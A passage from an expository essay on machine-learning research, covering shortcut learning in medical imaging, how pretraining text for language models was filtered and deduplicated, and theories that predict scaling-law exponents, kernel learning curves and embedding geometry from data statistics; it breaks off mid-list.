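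That last test matters because a network may not use all the information it could. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a model for tissue images whose internal features identified the hospital with an AUC of 0.948. Removing most of the hospital information cut that AUC to 0.579, but the AUC for detecting disease only fell from 0.982 to 0.961. Judging by the first AUC alone would have greatly overstated how much the model relied on hospital information to detect disease.

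Even a test at a different hospital would miss some shortcuts. Zech and colleagues mention that many of NIH's X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A network might learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. It could do well wherever doctors use the same treatment, and then miss the condition in patients who have just arrived at the emergency department. A radiologist could have foreseen this by looking at some of the images, if told that the network was meant for untreated patients.

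## How were better training texts for language models found?

Nobody can tell which of two collections of a trillion words will produce the better language model just by looking at them, so developers mostly find out by training on samples of both. A radiologist looking at X-rays, by contrast, at least knows what a network ought to pay attention to.

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that dates back to 2007. Turning it into a training set takes four main steps, though their order varies.

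1. An extraction program takes the text out of each page's code and tries to leave out menus and cookie notices.
2. A small classifier identifies the language, and the developers keep only pages in the languages they want.
3. Quality filters drop pages that look like spam or gibberish. Some filters are simple rules, such as a limit on repeated lines, and others are trained classifiers.
4. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies.

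Developers use ablations to choose between versions of a step in preparing training text. They train identical small models on equal amounts of text from each version, then keep the version whose model scores best on benchmarks.

Common Crawl supplies ready-made plain text, for example, but with a lot of clutter. Its version of a 1990 newspaper list of flea markets includes a browser warning, a login link and the newspaper's entire menu. To see how much this matters, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained models with 1.4 billion weights on three versions of the same pages. The ready-made text led to a score of 20.7, and two better extraction programs led to 24.1 and 24.5. These scores average 22 tasks, after rescaling each so that guessing earns 0 and perfection earns 100:

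score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

If guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, a model that gets 40% right on a test with four choices scores 20. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) noticed by eye that website menus were left in the training text, and their ablation confirmed that removing them helps.

### 416 experiments and a simple classifier

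Li and colleagues built a shared test bed with 240 trillion tokens of raw web text and fixed training recipes at five scales. On one H100, an Nvidia graphics processor, a run takes 26 hours at the smallest scale and 7,300 hours at the largest. They ran 416 baseline experiments and estimate the total at 1.2 million H100 hours. At $2 an hour, the price *Olmo 3* uses in its own accounts, this comes to $2.4 million, nearly as much as the $2.75 million it reports for training its 32-billion-weight model.

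The most influential experiments compared quality filters. The table gives the scores of models with 1.4 billion weights.

| How the filter chooses pages | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple rules only | 27.5 |
| Many links from other sites (PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Removing pages with similar meanings | 27.1 |
| Classifier on a language model's summary of the page | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is suitable | 28.6 |
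| Text that a small language model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| A variant of the same idea | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The best-performing method, fastText, is one of the simplest. It scores a page by the words and pairs of neighboring words it contains, and it runs quickly on ordinary processors. Li and colleagues trained it to separate 200,000 good examples from 200,000 random web pages, then kept the highest-scoring tenth of the pages.

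The choice of good examples mattered a lot. A 7-billion-weight model scored 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles and 37.5 when they were a mixture like the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3. It scored 41.0 when half of the examples came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and the other half from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers partly written by OpenAI's models.

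fastText's one-point lead in the table is weaker evidence. Even with the standard training settings for 1.4-billion-weight models, the paper's scores for the final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, range from 30.2 to 31.7. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly study variation between runs. The 5.3-point advantage over Wikipedia is much harder to attribute to chance.

Li and colleagues also tested whether people can recognize good training text. Sixteen AI students and professors read about the tasks that the models would face, then judged 499 random pages, with three judgments per page. On average, two judges agreed 71% of the time. The filter that prompts a language model about each page matched the human majority best, with an AUC of about 82%, but the model trained on the pages it chose scored only about 28.5. The best and worst fastText filters both had an AUC of about 73%,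 and several fastText filters led to scores above 31. Agreement with people was therefore almost useless for predicting which filter would work. Nobody trained a model on pages chosen by people, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a model would do. The researchers suspect that people would pick too narrow a range of pages.

### The duplicates that were better than the originals

FineWeb, a dataset from the company Hugging Face, contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 of Common Crawl's periodic snapshots of the web. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models of 1.71 billion weights each to design it, which took about 80,000 H100 hours. They usually trained each model on 28 billion tokens, but used 350 billion for some deduplication tests. For every version of the data, they trained two models on different random samples and averaged the scores.

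To find near-copies they used MinHash, which avoids comparing every pair of pages directly. The method breaks a page into overlapping sequences of five words, converts each sequence into an effectively random number, and keeps the smallest. The chance that two pages share the same smallest number equals their similarity s, the proportion of their combined sequences that occur in both. Penedo and colleagues repeated this with 112 different conversions, in 14 groups of 8, and counted two pages as duplicates if all 8 numbers matched in any group. The probability of a match is

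P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is 5% for a similarity of 0.5, 77% for 0.75 and more than 99.9% for 0.9.

In the FineWeb project, researchers expected that removing duplicates across all their snapshots of the web at once would raise models' scores. They worked back from the newest snapshot and deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones, which reduced the total from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. But a model trained on the result scored little better than one trained on text with the duplicates left in, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier public dataset.

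To test how removing duplicates across web snapshots affects training text, researchers trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot. One used the 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication, and the other used 171 billion tokens from the deleted part, after duplicates within it were removed. The deleted text produced the better model. The surviving pages contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and bad formatting. This is probably because good pages stay online for years and appear again in later snapshots, so deduplication deletes the older copies and keeps pages that soon vanished from the web.

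Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and matched RefinedWeb's score. A page that stays online for years then appears many times in the data, which is probably a rough way of giving better pages more weight. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies. DCLM-Baseline fits this explanation, since Li and colleagues saw no harm from its duplicates, even though MinHash would delete 85% of its pages if applied to the whole dataset at once.

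Penedo and colleagues also used the failed version to design filters. They computed more than 50 statistics on it and on the better version of the same 2013 snapshot, and the differences gave them 16 candidate rules. They tested these by training models on the filtered text and kept the three that helped most, which remove pages with too few lines ending in punctuation, too much repeated text or too many short lines. Together these rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about one point.

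### Selecting for educational value

Meta and Microsoft had selected educational pages to train their language models Llama 3 and Phi-3, but kept the datasets private. Penedo and colleagues borrowed the idea for their best-known filter. They had Llama 3 rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and emphasized school-level knowledge in the instructions so that the model wouldn't favor technical papers. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 H100 hours, and kept the pages it rated 3 or higher.

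The result, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens. With equal amounts of training text, it raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The threshold was a compromise, since stricter selection lowered scores on other benchmarks such as HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense.

Both this filter and the less successful one in Li and colleagues' table depend on a language model's ratings of pages. One uses ratings of educational value and the other uses ratings of general suitability for training, so the wording of the question given to the model may matter a lot. But the filters also differed in other ways, and neither project tested the wording separately.

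### What has replaced them

Newer open recipes mostly combine and refine these steps. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC builds on Li and colleagues' work. Nvidia also made ClimbMix by grouping web pages by content and adjusting how much of each group to include. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by 27%.

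For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI returned to removing duplicates from the whole collection at once, then repeated the better documents. This should avoid the problem Penedo and colleagues had, because the number of copies now depends on a measure of quality rather than on how often a crawler visited a page. The recipe also adds scientific papers converted from PDF files, and the final mixture has about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion. The later Olmo 3.1 Think model improved through longer reinforcement learning rather than a new pretraining mixture.

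Small models score no better than chance on many tests, so the Olmo team also redesigned its benchmarks. They grouped similar tasks, dropped noisy tasks or added questions to them, and developed substitute measures that show progress earlier.

The 2024 datasets are still useful. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline averaged 42.4 over 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.2 for academic parts of Nemotron-CC and 36.5 for FineWeb-Edu. Three benchmarks account for about three quarters of the gap between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. On one of them, a trivia quiz, the FineWeb-Edu model got 0.7% right, which looks more like trouble with the answer format than missing knowledge.

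### Code, toxic text and junk

Many developers believe that training a model on computer code improves its reasoning about other subjects. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the company Cohere reported that adding code to pretraining improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, adding filtered code from GitHub to DCLM-Baseline lowered the score from 31.7 to 30.0. That drop is barely larger than the spread between their scores for DCLM-Baseline alone under the standard settings, so it is weak evidence of harm and no evidence of a benefit. The effect probably depends on which text the code replaces and which tests are used.

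Adding Wikipedia, books and other carefully chosen sources along with code had a similarly mixed effect. It raised the score of C4, an older web dataset, by 2.2 points but lowered the score of DCLM-Baseline by 1.2 points. Such sources can evidently improve on average web text but be worse than the best web text.

Quality filters can also remove code by accident. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues' classifier selected fewer pages with code than a method designed to select varied text, even though code made up 18.2% of OpenHermes 2.5.

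Including some toxic text in pretraining data can make a model easier to correct. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models pretrained with different amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it were more toxic at first, but they also recognized toxic text better and represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts. Methods for reducing toxicity after pretraining therefore worked better on them, although too much toxic text could reverse the benefit.

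This finding comes from a case study of one kind of unwanted text, and the study leaves open whether it extends to others, such as dishonest text. A result from Li and colleagues is consistent with the finding. Their 7-billion-weight model, trained on heavily filtered text, identified toxic comments less accurately than Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models of similar size. But those models differ from theirs in many other ways, and nobody tried to make them less toxic in that comparison.

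In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) question whether filtering helps at all given enough computing power. They compared 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. The raw text was a poor choice for a model with 15 million weights, but with at least 330 million weights and enough passes through the data, it gave a lower loss than any filtered version. Even adding pages with their words in random order eventually helped.

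Mohri and colleagues offer an explanation based on a very simple model that predicts by multiplying matrices. Its lowest possible error is

error = Σ_{j>r} σ_j² + noise

Here r is the number of patterns the model has room for, and σ_j is the strength of the jth strongest pattern in the data, whether it comes from good text or junk. A small model has to leave some patterns out, and junk can take the place of useful ones. Once r is large enough to include them all, the sum is zero and junk does no harm. The formula assumes that the model can tell the different kinds of input apart, so it doesn't apply to false statements that look just like true ones. For example, a model will learn the false claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it reads it often enough.

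This limits the 2024 filtering results but does not refute them. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the full 240 trillion tokens, training on raw text would start to outperform training on text filtered with RefinedWeb's filters at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so the estimate could be far off.

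### AI agents that curate data

In 2026 several groups used AI agents, language models that write and run code on their own, to search for better training text. Meng and colleagues had agents based on three models write 1,200 programs for selecting 2.6% of the documents in ClimbMix. They scored each program by training four copies of a 125-million-weight model for about ten minutes each. The 4,800 runs took about 800 H100 hours, a hundredth of what FineWeb's experiments took.

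The gains were tiny. The search measured loss in bits per byte, and the best program by that measure reached 0.9475, compared with 0.9484 for choosing documents at random. The advantage disappeared in models with 1.3 billion weights, and differences in benchmark scores were not statistically significant at any size. The test was hard because the agents started from a collection that Nvidia had already filtered. Measuring loss on an ordinary portion of ClimbMix also favored random selection. Under the same conditions, Li and colleagues' classifier, the winner of 2024, did clearly worse than random selection.

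Xu and colleagues' agents got a larger gain without training any models during the search. The agents wrote instructions for cleaning web pages, tried them on 500 documents, and rated 50 pairs of original and cleaned text from 1 to 10. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), which appears to describe the same work, reports 30 rounds of this process for each of 8 categories of text. The agents reduced 672 billion tokens from Nemotron-CC to 504 billion, and the average score of the 3-billion-weight models rose from 40.2 to 44.1.

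Four multiple-choice tests account for 88% of that gain. The model trained on the original text scored close to chance on all four, so the cleaned text may have taught the new model how to handle such questions as much as it taught new knowledge. Still, the researchers apparently found a real improvement just by reading before-and-after pairs, and needed full training runs only to confirm it.

Agents seem better at running experiments than at choosing them. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), agents working with image-and-text fine-tuning data matched strong published methods within ten rounds, but they mostly made small adjustments to what they already had. They explored more widely when the researchers required them to adapt a published method in every round. With this requirement, one agent beat the published methods using a tenth of the data. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026)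 sets up a similar loop in which agents search a public library for fine-tuning datasets, train on them and revise their plan.

### Did these findings have to come by trial?

Some of the improvements were predictable without training a model. Anyone who looks at Common Crawl's ready-made text can guess that removing the website menus will help, and the ablations only measured how much. The educational filter was also an informed guess, borrowed from developers who had already tried the idea.

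Theorists had partly predicted this result. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which Cheng, Asi and Duchi argued that cleaning data is a mistake if the model is flexible enough to represent the noise. Other researchers had advised looser filters for larger budgets. But nobody seems to have expected that unfiltered data could give the best results, or that scrambled pages would help.

The failure of global deduplication surprised the people who ran it, but they might have caught it without training anything. Reading a few hundred of the surviving pages from 2013 would have revealed the keyword lists and advertisements. People judged pages poorly in Li and colleagues' test, but they were ranking ordinary pages that had already passed a spam filter, which is harder than noticing that a whole collection has filled up with spam.

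Forum explanations worked better than Wikipedia as examples of good text, which is stronger evidence that such choices have to be tested by training. In hindsight, the reason may be that most of the benchmarks consist of questions and the forum explanations answer questions. But the same reasoning would have favored having a language model judge whether a page is useful, which worked less well. FineWeb's filters give a rough idea of how far measurement can go without training, since statistics narrowed more than 50 possible filters to 16, but training was needed to pick the best three.

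Some general findings reduce the number of experiments needed to choose training data. Li and colleagues found that three datasets ranked in almost the same order under five training settings, and that good datasets stayed good with two other architectures, including Mamba. Developers can therefore usually compare datasets with a single training recipe, and rankings from small models mostly hold for larger ones. The explanation based on a model's capacity suggests loosening filters as computing budgets grow. These findings don't determine the best filter for a new collection, as the classifier's failure on ClimbMix shows.

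## Can a network's performance be calculated from measured statistics of its data?

FineWeb's designers used statistics to shorten their list of filters, but they had no formula for predicting anything about a trained model from those statistics. Such a formula now exists for one property of language models, the exponent of the scaling law that relates loss to the amount of training text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates this exponent from only two measured properties of the text. The formula has no adjustable constants, unlike the law for induction heads, whose constants were fitted to training runs.

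### From correlations to a scaling law

The calculation starts from the distance over which a model can use earlier words to predict later ones. In "The dog that had chased the cats was tired", the choice of "was" over "were" depends on "dog", six words earlier. A model can learn to use such a connection only after training on enough examples to distinguish it from coincidence. Connections over longer distances tend to be weaker, so they take more text to learn.

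To measure these connections, Cagnetta and colleagues take every pair of tokens a and b and compute

C(n) = p(a, with b following n tokens later) − p(a) × p(b)

Suppose token a makes up 5% of a text and token b 0.1%. If the two were unrelated, b would appear n tokens after a at 0.005% of positions. If the actual figure is 0.02%, C is the difference, 0.00015. The researchers reduce the table of these values to its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern of association in the table. This value falls with distance roughly as n^(−β).

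A sample of P tokens gives only an estimate of C, with a random error proportional to P^(−1/2). In the example, the error is about 0.00014 with 10,000 tokens, nearly as large as C itself, and a tenth of that with a million. Connections at distance n become detectable once their strength exceeds the error, so the longest context that a model can use, n*, grows with the amount of text:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

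The other measurement is how much a longer context helps. Let H_n be the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach by looking at the previous n tokens. Someone who has read only "of the" can't guess the next word well. Someone who has read the whole page does better but is still often wrong, so H_n falls towards a floor, H_∞, that is above zero. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches the floor as a power law, H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ). Replacing n with n* gives the loss L of a model trained on P tokens:

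L − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The exponent is γ/(2β) only if the model quickly learns to use the context within its reach well. If its predictions within that range improve more slowly, as P^(−δ) with δ smaller than γ/(2β), then the exponent is δ, which the two statistics don't determine.

### Results for two datasets

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In TinyStories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is

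0.325 / (2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.185

In WikiText, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94, which gives

0.265 / (2 × 0.94) ≈ 0.141

With the TinyStories values, doubling the distance divides the strength of the connections by 1.84, so a model needs 1.84² ≈ 3.4 times as much text to use twice the context. Using twice the context removes 20% of the loss above the floor. At that rate, halving that loss takes about 42 times as much text. For WikiText, it takes about 136 times as much.

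To test the predictions, the researchers trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each dataset. They tuned the training settings for each amount and checked that larger models did no better, to ensure that only the amount of text limited the loss. The table compares the predicted exponents with those fitted to the learning curves, starting from the smallest amounts of text.

| Exponent | TinyStories | WikiText |
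|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the two statistics | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
| Fitted to the first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted to the first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Fitted to the first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | no data |

The agreement is good for a formula with no adjustable parameters. On TinyStories, though, the fitted exponent falls as the fit includes more text, and with 12 points it barely overlaps the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the law to fail once the usable context approaches the model's maximum context length, which may explain the decline.

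The WikiText prediction is also less precise than it looks, because the predicted ranges cover one standard error either way, while the fitted ranges are 95% confidence intervals. A 95% range for the WikiText prediction would run from about 0.09 to 0.19, which includes the TinyStories exponent.

A more demanding test plots loss against the amount of text separately for each context length n. These curves differ a lot, since predicting from 50 tokens is a different problem from predicting from two. According to the theory, multiplying each loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of text by n^(2β) should make them all fall on a single curve. The rescaled curves matched very closely, and the match got visibly worse when the researchers used values of β or γ far from the measured ones.

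The exception was a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories. Its curves lined up best when β was about 0.65, which would imply an exponent of 0.25, but its overall loss was still consistent with an exponent of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

### What the formula can't yet do

Language models wrote TinyStories, so WikiText is the only test on natural data. Its statistics are messier, with correlations that follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and another beyond that. The researchers used the first power law, and their central estimate of γ for WikiText rests on only three points.

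They also needed trained models to measure γ. Counting works for pairs of tokens, but their vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows more than 10³⁹ possible contexts of ten tokens, and almost none of these occur in a dataset. They therefore trained models on increasing amounts of text and took the loss at each context length as an upper limit on H_n. Different architectures gave nearly the same γ, and so did infini-gram, a method that looks up and counts matching passages instead of training a network. This agreement makes the use of trained models less circular than it looks. In 2016 Ryosuke Takahira and colleagues had estimated a similar exponent, 0.23, by compressing text, mostly news articles.

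In principle, then, one could predict the exponent without training a network, but the researchers got γ from the models they had trained on the most text, and by then they could have read the exponent off the learning curve. So far the formula is more useful for explaining scaling laws than for avoiding training runs.

The exponent also gives only the rate of improvement. Two architectures could have the same exponent even if one needs ten times as much text as the other to reach any given loss. Li and colleagues could not have used the exponent to choose a quality filter, because they needed to know which text gives the best benchmark scores at a fixed budget.

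The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism limits those models. They expect shallow networks and kernel methods to learn more slowly than the formula implies. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, may do better, since they beat the equivalent limit on toy data from hierarchical grammars.

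### Power laws from data without any

Many theorists have suggested that loss follows a power law because the data do, as in Zipf's law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) gives a counterexample, in which loss follows a power law but the data do not. The data come from a random graph of 8,192 points joined by 53,292 links. A walker moves from point to point by choosing one of the available links at random, and the list of points it visits serves as a text in which each point is a token. The tokens are all about equally common, and correlations between them fade exponentially with distance in the text, which is faster than any power law.

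The losses of two-layer transformers trained on these walks still followed a power law, with a data exponent of about 0.75. The power law fitted the losses with a mean squared error about 24 times smaller than that of an exponential curve.

The transformer's exponent of 0.75 would have been hard to deduce. Predicting the next point only requires a table of probabilities, and Barkeshli and colleagues prove that filling in the table by counting makes the excess loss fall as 1/P, an exponent of 1. The transformer learned more slowly from the same data, even though the task can be fully described in a few lines. Barkeshli and colleagues do not derive the transformer's exponent.

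This doesn't contradict Cagnetta and colleagues. In a random walk, the next point depends only on the current one, so a longer context never helps and all the improvement comes from better use of a single token (in their terms, only δ matters). But the result does mean that a power law in the loss is not evidence for their mechanism. The evidence has to come from the matching exponents and the way the curves line up.

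Another of Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments is harder to reconcile with the theory. They generated text from the frequencies of token pairs in FineWeb-Edu, which removes every connection longer than one token. The data exponent was 0.55, compared with 0.41 for the real text under the same settings. Removing all the long-range structure therefore changed the exponent by 0.14. That is not much more than the 0.10 change from adjusting the training settings and context length, which raised the exponent for real text to 0.51. If the slow growth of usable context limits learning from real text, one might expect removing the long-range structure to make a larger difference. But the experiments differ from Cagnetta and colleagues' in too many ways to settle the matter.

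One of those differences is the method of fitting. Suppose that the lowest achievable loss is 2, and that four times as much text lowers a model's loss from 4 to 3. The excess over the minimum halves from 2 to 1, which gives an exponent of 0.5. Someone who ignored the minimum would see the loss fall by only a quarter and get an exponent of 0.21. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that ignoring it can understate exponents by more than a factor of two, and they found an error nearly that large in published results for the Pythia models.

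Cagnetta and colleagues fit straight lines on logarithmic axes to both γ and the learning curves, which assumes that the floor is zero. This lowers both fitted exponents, so the agreement between prediction and measurement may well still hold under a better fit. But 0.185 and 0.141 are probably too low for the excess loss, and halving it may take much less than 42 or 136 times as much text.

### Calculating the error itself

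Researchers can predict both the actual error and its rate of decline for kernel regression, a simpler method than neural networks. Kernel regression labels a new image by combining the labels of the training images according to a fixed measure of similarity, the kernel. Theorists study it partly because an infinitely wide neural network, set up in a certain way, behaves identically.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, used two measurements. One is the covariance of the pixels, which shows the main directions in which images vary, such as overall brightness. The other is a breakdown of the correct labels into simple patterns along those directions, called Hermite polynomials. If z is an image's position along one direction, the simplest patterns are z itself and (z² − 1)/√2. Each pattern has a priority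 λ, and kernel regression learns patterns with a higher λ from fewer examples:

λ = c_k × v₁^(a₁) × v₂^(a₂) × …

Here v₁ is the variance of the images along direction 1, a₁ is the degree of the pattern in that direction, k is the sum of the degrees, and c_k is a number that depends on the kernel. For example, if v₁ = 0.5, v₂ = 0.02, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.2, the straight-line pattern along direction 1 has a priority of 0.5, the curved pattern along the same direction has 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05, and the straight-line pattern along direction 2 has 0.02. The method therefore learns the curved pattern along direction 1, where the variance is high, before the straight-line pattern along direction 2, where it is low.

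The expected error for any number of training images can be calculated from these priorities using known results about kernels. The predicted errors closely matched the measured errors on several image collections, both for artificial labels and for real labels reduced to two classes.

Karkada and colleagues proved the formula only for data with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution and for kernels that change slowly with distance. No collection of photographs is exactly Gaussian, so applying the formula to one is an approximation. The approximation worked best on the most complex data. It was most accurate for small color photographs, followed by images of house numbers, handwritten digits, and ordinary tables of data. This is probably because a complex image combines many independent influences, whose sum tends to follow a bell curve.

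They also trained three-layer neural networks, which, unlike kernel regression, learn their own features. When the correct answer was a single Hermite polynomial, the training time was roughly proportional to 1/√λ. In the example above, the straight pattern in the weak direction would take about 1.6 times as long to learn as the curved one in the strong direction. This prediction about neural networks comes from the statistics of images, but it concerns artificial labels, and nobody has used it to predict how well such a network recognizes dogs.

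### Why the months form a circle

Researchers have also predicted how networks represent words internally. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in space. Studies in 2024 and 2025 found that the points for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in order, and that a linear formula can recover a city's latitude and longitude from its point. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived both patterns from how often words appear near each other.

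Their proof covers word embeddings, a simpler kind of model that learns a point for each word from these co-occurrences alone.

1. For each pair of words, compare how often they occur together with how often they would by chance.
2. For months, the result depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and March go together about as much as June and August do.
3. The strongest patterns in any table with this symmetry are waves, and the two strongest have a period of one year.
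4. The model uses these two waves as coordinates, so month t lies at (cos(2πt/12), sin(2πt/12)), up to scale, which is a point on a circle.

Shorter waves have smaller amplitudes and add ripples to the circle. Years in history don't repeat, so they form an open curve, and places form a curved sheet.

Most of this explains patterns that others had already observed, but Karkada and colleagues also made two new predictions. Plotting any two coordinates of the years against each other should give Lissajous curves, the looping figures traced by two combined oscillations. The squared error in estimating a year from its coordinates should halve each time the number of coordinates doubles. Both predictions held for embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

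The circle still appeared when the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. (They left out May, which is also a verb.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more in some seasons than in others, and these were enough to put the months in order. Someone who had measured only how often months occur together would have wrongly predicted that the circle would disappear.

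The circle of months may come closest to a deduction of all the results in this area. Anyone who knows the calendar could guess that neighboring months are mentioned together more often than distant ones, and the circle follows from that mathematically. The proof doesn't cover large language models, although the patterns there match well. These models also adjust the point that represents a word to fit its context, so "May" moves into place on the circle once the sentence makes clear that it is a month. Karkada and colleagues have no theory of this adjustment.

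### Forecasting failures from word frequencies

Knowing roughly which texts and tasks are common can be enough to forecast where a language model will make mistakes. This idea goes back to a preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). In the published version, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tested five models of the time, including GPT-4. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

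P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose a model has to decode a cipher, and the correct sentence says that some names were "chanted" for security reasons. By the model's estimate, the coded letters fit "chanted" 20 times as well as "changed", but "changed" is 100 times as common in such a sentence. The model then rates "changed", the wrong word, as five times as likely. A perfect decoder would give "changed" zero probability, so its frequency wouldn't matter. A network that learned from examples rarely rules out a word completely, and GPT-4 did answer "changed".

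McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks with a single right answer. They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, and that the probability of the input would matter less. The experiments mostly confirmed this:

- On rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.
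- Rot-13 is over 100 times as common online as rot-12. GPT-4 got at least half of the messages right for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and less than 3% for every other shift.
- When counting the words in a list, models were often more accurate for multiples of ten, which occur more often in text.
- The probability of the input had little effect on most tasks. It had a large effect when the models had to recall a public figure's birthday, which they can't work out from the name.

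Unlike the formulas for exponents and kernels, this reasoning gives the direction of an effect but not its size. Counting ciphers in web text shows that rot-12 should be harder than rot-13, but not that GPT-4 would almost always fail at rot-12. Claude 3, by contrast, did well on some rare shifts. The researchers also chose tasks they expected to be hard for the models, so the results don't show how much frequency matters in everyday use.

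The forecast also depends on how developers train their models. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. But most of the gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters.

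A gap reappeared on harder versions of the tasks. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens to decode rot-12 than rot-13, even where its accuracy was the same.

By 2026 some tasks of this kind had become too easy to show such differences. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with it, and the two Claude models among them made no mistakes either way. This test didn't compare common answers with rare ones, so it is unclear whether current models still show the effect on tasks that are hard for them.

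### A theory of data and a theory of learning

Simon and colleagues want a theory of both the data and the learning rule. One could argue for concentrating on the data, since the learning rule is already known exactly and nobody can describe the data. But in the random-walk experiments, the researchers knew everything about the data, and the exponent still depended on the learner. It was 1 for counting and 0.75 for a transformer. A theory of the learner isn't enough either. The kernel formula is a fairly complete theory of one learner, but it can't predict anything without the covariance of the images.

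Many natural datasets seem to share the same few regularities, so they may not each need a separate theory. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law in a wide range of texts. In natural photographs, variations weaken as a power law as they become finer, and large image collections are close enough to Gaussian for the kernel formula to work. Correlations between words faded at similar rates in TinyStories and WikiText (β of 0.88 and 0.94, respectively). A theorist could therefore guess the shape of these curves for a new collection of text and would need samples mainly to find the exponents.

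Simon and colleagues count behavior that recurs across different models and tasks as one of five signs that a theory of deep learning is emerging. The kernel study is an example of the kind of theory they mean, but it is hardly independent support, since Simon, Karkada and Turnbull worked on both papers. They hope such a theory will eventually provide tools for designing datasets, and they expect it to describe averages and leave out most details. The theory might predict how much a model's loss will fall if it is trained on twice as much text, or which kinds of pattern the model will learn first, but not whether the model will know the capital of a particular country.

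## Do findings from artificial tasks carry over to natural data?

Nobody can write down the distribution of English text, but researchers can write rules that generate artificial sequences and train networks on those instead. They then know every property of the distribution, can change one while holding the others fixed, and can generate as many examples as they need. In WikiText, for instance, researchers can't separately vary the rate at which correlations fade with distance (β) and the rate at which longer contexts lower the loss (γ). Cagnetta and colleagues point out that researchers can set the two independently in an artificial grammar. However, a finding from artificial data may hold only for the rules that generated the data.

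### Grammars and invented biographies

Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues introduced the random hierarchy model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). It imitates the way sentences consist of phrases and phrases consist of words. A label expands into s symbols, each of those expands into s lower symbols, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m alternative expansions, which the researchers draw at random once and then keep. A tiny grammar with s, m and L all equal to 2 might have these rules:

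- X becomes A B or C A.
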